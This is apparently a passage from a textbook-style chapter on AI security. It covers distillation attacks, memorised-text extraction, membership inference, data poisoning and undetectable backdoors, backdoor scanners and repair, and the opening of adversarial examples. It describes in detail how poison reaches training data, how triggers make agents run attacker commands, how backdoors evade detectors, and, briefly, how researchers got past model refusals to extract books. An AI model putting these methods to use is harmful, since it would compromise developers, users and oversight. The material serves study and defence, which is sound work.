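With language models, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write tasks for it to practise on. The student can differ from the teacher in size, design and parameters. It learns the teacher's skills mainly in the areas the prompts cover, so the copy is usually partial. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article for the security company NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) noted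 that developers had already used GPT-4's outputs widely to train other language models.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the 2026 dispute is about distilling a competitor's. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with that of unrelated customers.

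Many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

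In September, three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of its use, the restricted capabilities it targeted and the methods the companies used to avoid detection.

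China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly instead defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. These points fairly defend distillation in general, but they do not address the charge that companies used fake accounts to get around a ban.

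Anthropic's account is specific enough to be credible, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for chip export controls, which it says the affair supports. The agencies' advisory is less reliable on some details. It dates the distillation for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, and these came out in August and September 2025.

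It is also unclear how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the advisory measures distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

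The idea of unauthorised access covers part of this case, because the accounts were fraudulent, but not a paying customer in a permitted country who saves the answers and trains a rival model on them. That customer breaks the contract but passes every access check, like the receptionist who looks up a neighbour's file. The clinics could stop the receptionist by restricting which files each employee may open. An AI company can't restrict answers in the same way, because this customer wants the same answers as everyone else.

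### Training data in the parameters

Queries can also expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. They extracted a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 faces on their own computer. Reconstructing the faces directly from the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries.

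Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The standard test takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Because models usually choose tokens with some randomness, a better test calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

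p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability that a model will reproduce a particular fifty-token passage exactly is tiny for almost any text it has not memorised. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it would get all fifty right only about once in 200 attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on the full text of 200 books with 14 models. They counted a passage as extracted if a model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of a few, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages that it would continue correctly at least half the time covered 43 per cent of *Harry Potter*, and those it would continue correctly at least one time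 in a hundred covered 91 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4 per cent. Starting from just the first few words of *Harry Potter*'s opening chapter, the researchers got the model to produce a near-perfect copy of the book.

To check that the test was detecting memory rather than good guessing, they also applied it to books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, which makes the positive results convincing.

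Averages can hide such cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books that the researchers used. A company that looked only at this figure might call memorisation a rare fault, even though George Orwell's publisher could find almost all of *1984* in the file.

Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against copying text, but these do not remove the text the models have memorised. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3, neither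 of which refused. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. After getting around the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter.

These figures cannot be used to rank the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model. They also picked mostly books that they expected models to have memorised, and even so most attempts recovered no more than a tenth of a book. But the results show that a model can still contain memorised text that it refuses to reproduce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) supports this. It describes training GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the full text of book passages, then testing them on other books, and reports that such training activates word-for-word recall.

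If a model can reproduce a long passage that was not in its input, the passage must be encoded in its parameters, as the legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argue. The parameter file is therefore a partial copy of the training data, and everyone who downloads the model gets that part of the data too.

Suppose a hospital trains an assistant on all its patient files and lets every employee use it. Previously, only cancer specialists could open the oncology records, but the assistant doesn't store who was allowed to read each file. OWASP warns that the original access rights no longer apply once data is in a generative model. The hospital should therefore treat the model's parameters as at least as sensitive as the most private record they may contain. In practice, nccdavid notes, organisations may protect a model less strictly than the records it learned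 from.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a developer used it to train a model. If a hospital trained a model only on the files of HIV patients, anyone who learns that a particular person's file was among them also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss, which training lowers for examples in the dataset. The attacker calculates the loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. But a predictable sentence has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it, and an unusual one may have a high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of tests that apply one threshold to every record.

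A likelihood ratio test corrects for how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and measures the loss that each gives it. The attacker then asks which group the target model resembles more:

Λ = P(observed loss | record was in the data) / P(observed loss | record was not)

Suppose the loss averages 2 in the models trained with the record and 3 in the others, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 5, meaning that loss is about five times as likely if the record was in the training data. This is some evidence of membership, but if only one in a hundred candidate records was in the data, the chance that this one was is still only about 5 per cent.

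Researchers used to score membership inference attacks by the share of correct guesses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that this score doesn't show whether an attack can confidently identify any member of the training set. They proposed measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. By that measure, most earlier attacks did poorly, and the paper's likelihood ratio attack was ten times as powerful.

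Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters each, to test how well the likelihood ratio attack works on language models. When the target model had seen each example once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better on one small model when examples were repeated. Its AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained the model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

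Some earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8 with attacks that used much less compute. Many of them compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it, so the attacks may have detected the age of a text rather than whether it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could infer that an example was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A developer whose model passes one kind of test therefore cannot assume it would pass the other.

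### Which controls help

Cryptographers also have to assume that attackers can choose inputs and study outputs, so they design ciphers whose outputs do not reveal the key. Language models have no such protection. Even if they did, attackers could still distill them, because an answer that is useful to a customer is also useful as a training example. Most controls therefore make copying slower or more expensive but do not prevent it.

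**Rate limits** work best against attacks that need many queries. They are useless for protecting the logistic model above, which can be copied with three. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have taken up to 400 million queries, which would keep one account busy for 15 months at ten queries a second. An attacker with a thousand accounts could finish in half a day. The distillers Anthropic described averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which many genuine customers would exceed.

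Coarser outputs have a similar effect. If the API in the logistic example rounded its answers to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the attacker would calculate a bias of −0.85 and weights of 0.85 and 1.69. These are all wrong by the same factor, so the copy still gives the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every input. Even with labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues extracted models that matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. People who distil language models need only the text, which a company cannot make much coarser without spoiling its product.

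The US agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. This control may work, but it is risky because a company that suspects the wrong customer secretly damages the integrity of a service that the customer pays for and may rely on.

**Differential privacy** protects the training data and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models it might produce,

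P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change which model training is likely to produce. The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the guarantee. It also limits membership inference. If δ is zero, an attack can correctly identify members at most e^ε times as often as it wrongly flags non-members. With ε = 1 and one false positive per thousand non-members, it can find at most about 2.7 members per thousand. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

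Developers usually get this guarantee by limiting how far any single example can move the parameters in each training step, then adding random noise to the step. The noise makes the model less accurate. Larger batches of examples reduce its effect but need more computing power. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because hiding the influence of one record also hides anything the model could have learned only from that record. The guarantee is also weaker for repeated information. If a secret appears in ten records, ε for the ten together is ten times as large, so a famous book that appears on thousands of websites gets little protection. Differential privacy also does not stop distillation, because it hides individual records but preserves the general skills that a competitor wants.

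Several ordinary security ideas still work well, and the most reliable is to collect less data. A model cannot leak a record that its developer removed before training, and removing duplicates makes the model less likely to memorise the records that remain.

Protection against web scraping also carries over to AI models. Airlines and shops have long tried to stop programs from copying prices from their public web pages. Each request is permitted on its own, so the companies look for unusual volumes, repeated patterns and accounts that share an address or a payment card. Anthropic uses much the same signals to detect distillation. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers exploited most, and it shares technical evidence with other laboratories and cloud providers. Like a shop, it can make copying harder and more expensive, but it can't stop every copier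 while it serves customers.

Ordinary security methods also apply to side channels, which are leaks from the way a machine runs, such as how long it takes to answer or how it uses shared memory. Carlini and colleagues left side channels out of their attack on OpenAI's models, but they cite 2020 research in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Operators can keep customers on separate hardware and prevent secret information from affecting response times, as engineers already do for encryption software. These measures may slow the service a little, but they do not change the model's answers.

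## Poisoned training data and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or another component used in training, so that the developer's own training run builds the behavior the attacker wants into the model's parameters. An attacker can harm a model this way without querying it or breaking into the machines that hold it. The clinics faced nothing like this, because a false entry in one patient's record did not change how the server handled other patients' records.

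### Two optimisation problems

Suppose a developer has a clean dataset D, and an attacker manages to add a set P of up to k examples. The developer cannot tell which are which, so training fits the parameters to all of them:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ) over D and P together

The attacker judges the resulting model by a different measure, A, such as how often it makes a particular mistake, and looks for the P that maximises A(θ*(P)). This is a bilevel problem because the developer's optimisation is nested inside the attacker's.

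Suppose a developer predicts delivery time with a single number chosen to minimize squared error, which makes the prediction the average of the reported times. Ninety-nine honest drivers have each reported 10 minutes. An attacker who adds one report of 110 minutes moves the prediction to 11, and a report of 210 would move it to 12. If the developer discards every report above 50 minutes, one false report can raise the prediction to at most 10.4, because the filter restricts which reports the attacker can use.

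Nobody can solve the problem this way for a language model. An outside attacker doesn't know the rest of the data or the training settings, so they need examples that work across many possible training runs.

Some attackers simply want to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in whether their data contained poison. They compared perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share of the data, ε:

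Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Simple theory predicts a = 2, because a little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. But the damage still depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so an attacker who wants to degrade a model needs more poison when the developer has more clean data.

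Other attackers want one particular error, such as a face recognition model misidentifying a certain person. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. This is more flexible because the attacker can later add the trigger to any input.

Poisoning is an attack, and a backdoor is a vulnerability that the attack leaves inside the asset. On the clinics' server, a programmer's mistake created the vulnerability and criminals later found it. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the vulnerability and may be the only person who knows how to exploit it. Exploiting it is a second attack, which may come years later. Anyone who trains the model or can alter its parameter file can also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoned data.

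Catalogues of attacks tend to blur this distinction. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches its categories to those of NIST and ATLAS. ATLAS lists backdooring a model as a technique, alongside poisoning. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has five entries for what the guide calls data poisoning, and gives model poisoning three different numbers because it sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. People also disagree about whether a backdoored model should get a CVE number.

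### How poison gets into a dataset

Most early researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the consequences. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. When a domain name expires, anyone who buys it can replace the images at those addresses. The researchers checked ten such datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each. For LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger datasets, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent.

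Earlier attacks had succeeded with about that share, but those attackers could also change the captions, which the buyer of an old domain cannot. The researchers also showed that an attacker could get false text into the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make a bad edit just before a snapshot, and it would stay there after editors had removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at that time.

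Wikipedia is a tiny part of the text that language models learn from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They posted nothing on real sites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters that the developers of an open language model had used. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got past the filters:

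0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore get poison into the final dataset from about 13 pages in every 10,000, and would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated commenting could easily cover that many. The estimated success rate could be too high, because some sites block bots in ways that a saved page does not reveal. Another company's filters might also let through more or less of the poison. The same analysis showed that adverts are a poor route, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

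### The 250-document experiment

The number 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in this experiment.

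The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained each configuration three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

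The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The share of poisoned documents matters much less for backdoors than for attacks that degrade a model, plausibly because the clean documents never contain the trigger. Training on them moves the parameters towards ordinary text but doesn't counter what the model learns about the trigger, so it can learn both. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

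They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German in over 80 per cent of tests, again regardless of the amount of clean data.

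The backdoor in the main experiment made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have and of little use to most attackers. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The researchers measured the backdoor during and after pretraining, but did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

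### Harder backdoors need more poison

Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model use software tools in hidden ways when a trigger appeared. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Runs commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

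Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous attack. They tried to make an AI agent that types commands into a computer download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a kind of file path that could appear in an honest user's request, so the attacker would not have to insert anything later.

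When the trigger was the file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. A single attempt succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time on average. When the trigger was the rare string, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of requests. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

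This backdoor took around half a million documents. The attack failed in all five single runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. The 250-document result is therefore best read as the number of documents needed for one simple backdoor.

It is less clear whether larger models are easier to poison. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the file path was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle-sized one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. But when they used 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rate was 20.8 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which was trained on a larger dataset. These figures come from single runs, and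 results can vary greatly by chance. In three otherwise identical runs of the middle-sized model with the file path, the success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when the poisoning had a different aim, which was to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, poisoning at the same 0.1 per cent rate raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and only 2.6 in the largest. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a general preference is not a backdoor, so neither result establishes what would happen in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

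### What a signature can prove

Poisoning resembles a software supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through something the victim trusts, such as a library or an update. If criminals had tampered with the patch that the clinics' administrator downloaded, the administrator would have infected the clinics' server by installing it.

Software makers defend against this with hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. To sign a file, the maker computes a signature from it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A provenance record lists where each component came from and what people did to it.

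All three carry over to AI. A signature lets users detect a parameter file that somebody has swapped or altered on a download site. Hashes also stop the attack through expired domains, because a replaced picture no longer matches the hash that the dataset's maintainer recorded. Carlini and colleagues recommended this check, and six of the ten datasets adopted it. However, developers also lose harmless pictures that a website has resized, because resizing changes the hash.

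But a valid signature, like a matching hash, cannot show that the developer trained the model on clean data. A company that unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would still sign it, and the signature would pass every check.

Ordinary software has the same gap, because people can sign bad code. But other programmers can read the source code, rebuild the program from it and compare the result with the signed version. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, together with the training program and the random numbers it used. Nobody can read all that data. Repeating the training would cost as much as the first run, and if it gave an identical model, it would prove only that the model came from that data, because any backdoor would be in both copies.

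A provenance record has a similar limit. It may accurately identify a document as a comment from a gardening site without revealing that the document is poisoned. Still, the record lets a developer treat riskier sources differently, for example by removing comments or flagging pages where anyone can post, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Wikipedia's snapshots can include a delay to give editors time to undo vandalism. If someone later discovers that a source was poisoned, the developer can use the record to find which models were trained on it.

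### Backdoors that nobody can find

When provenance cannot rule out a backdoor, inspecting the finished model may not rule it out either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found this way. Their attacker is the company that trains the model, rather than an outsider who poisons the data. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it turn a rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

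They define two strengths of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program that can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true even when the program can read all the model's parameters. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

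The black-box construction hides a signature checker inside the model. It treats part of each input as a message m and the rest, z, as a possible signature. Write h for the honest model, whose answers are +1 or −1. The backdoored model is

h̃(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. If each message had only one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess would be right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. But someone who reads the parameters might notice the signature checker.

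To hide a backdoor from readers too, the researchers turned to a simpler kind of network, with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random and then fits only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term, and therefore the answer, changes sign.

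The trainer can use exactly the data and training program the bank asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. Telling these rigged numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of these problems for codes meant to resist quantum computers.

The theorem shows that some backdoors escape every efficient detector if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Detectors may still find many others, so the theorem does not make looking for backdoors pointless, although it is sometimes read that way. The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first layer stays random. Nobody has extended it to a language model in which training adjusts every layer, and the researchers left open whether such a backdoor would survive such training.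 They also thought that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces.

It also does not rule out prevention. A client could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the trainer used them, although producing the proof takes far more work than the training. A client could also neutralise a backdoor without finding it by running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

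### Scanners and their error rates

Researchers have built scanners for known types of backdoor. These scanners often work well on the models they were designed around but are less reliable on others.

A poisoned model may have memorised its trigger, so a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack gets the model to produce text without a prompt and looks for the trigger there. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

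Other scanners examine a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that measures how fine-tuning changed them. It produced no false alarms when all the models shared one training recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models that the researchers trained with a smaller step size. After they corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. They could make this correction only after finding the problem, and a buyer often doesn't know what recipe the seller used.

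The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) works without a clean model for comparison. It identified all three backdoored models in its test but also rated all five clean ones "suspicious", so a company that rejected every flagged model would have rejected all eight.

Older scanners can also fail completely against new attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on models that locate objects in pictures. A new scanner averaged about 96 per cent accuracy, while an older one scored 50 per cent, no better than chance, in every test of a type of attack it was not built for. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested defences with 5 per cent poison or less. Such low levels are realistic for an outsider who has to stay unnoticed, but a malicious developer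 can poison as much of the data as they like.

Small error rates also matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in a thousand models on a download site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and 1,998 clean ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Such a scanner is useful for choosing which models to examine further, but it can't certify that a model is clean.

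### Repair, and whether anyone can check it

The easiest repair is to filter the data before training, but only a few poisoned documents need to get through for an attack to work. If an attacker plants 5,000 and a filter removes 95 per cent, 250 remain. Filters also work best on poison that looks strange. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, to improve quality. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish and similar oddities, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that read like ordinary technical prose, which give a filter little to detect.

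Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents certainly removes whatever the model learned from them, but the developer has to know which documents to leave out and repeat the full training run. For a large language model, removing the effect of 250 pages this way could take months of work and a great deal of money.

Fine-tuning on clean data is much cheaper, but the evidence that it removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that prolonged clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated their Llama backdoor. About 100 corrective examples cut the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, but they directly countered the backdoor by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't easily write such examples.

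Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. After pretraining, the largest model ran the attacker's command on an average of 30 per cent of requests containing the file path. After the first stage of clean fine-tuning, the figure was 92 per cent, apparently because the model had learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Two more stages did not reduce it. Whether poisoning persists also depends on its aim. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, summarises earlier work in which three of four kinds of pretraining poison had measurable effects after safety training. The effect of the fourth, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, mostly faded.

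Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can make fine-tuning useless. The trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a slope of zero for every parameter, whatever the loss function. Training uses the slope to adjust parameters, so it would not change such a network, though the owner would notice that the model had stopped learning.

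Developers may also try to remove the part of the network responsible for a backdoor. This is difficult because recognising a trigger and acting on it can involve different parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

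Unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of retraining without the cost. The developer adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. If M is the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure, the goal is

U(M(D ∪ P), P) ≈ M(D)

where ≈ means that both sides produce much the same range of models. P appears on the left as something the developer must supply, so unlearning, like retraining, depends on finding the poison first. Comparing the result with M(D) would require the retrained model that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers can instead train separate models on separate parts of the data, combine their answers, and retrain only the one that saw the poison. That gives an exact result, but it is hard to do with a single large language model, which learns from all its data together.

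Whatever the method, the developer then has to check that it worked. Programmers could read the clinics' patch as well as test it, but a model's developer can only run tests. If 1,000 tests with the known trigger all pass, the true failure rate on similar tests is probably below 0.3 per cent. That result doesn't cover other triggers, which may well exist. In experiments described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attackers had never planted also set off backdoors. Scores on ordinary tasks don't help detect a backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned version of the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, and the clean version averaged 58.3 per cent.

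Because no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do. Its operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. An agent that cannot run programs from unknown addresses cannot carry out this attack, whatever the trigger was and however the backdoor got there. Engineers can check these ordinary security controls in the usual way. The controls offer much less protection when the harmful output is only text, such as a biased recommendation that a user reads and believes.

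## Adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An attacker can make a trained model misbehave by choosing its inputs, without ever touching its training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A backdoor also responds to a special input, but somebody has to plant its trigger during training, while evasion works even on models that honest developers trained on clean data.

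Suppose a model correctly gives an input x the label y. The attacker looks for a set of changes δ, one for each number in the input, such that

f_θ(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The bound ε is the most any one number may change. Researchers usually try to set it low enough that a person would give the altered picture the same label as the original.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model decides whether a greyscale picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model is logistic, like those that Tramèr and colleagues copied, so it turns a weighted sum of its inputs, called the score, into a probability. Some of the weights are 0.1 and the rest are -0.1. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01.

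The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, by amounts too small for a person to see. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the probability of a stop sign drops from 62 to 38 per cent.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule. If n inputs have weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by

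ε × m × n

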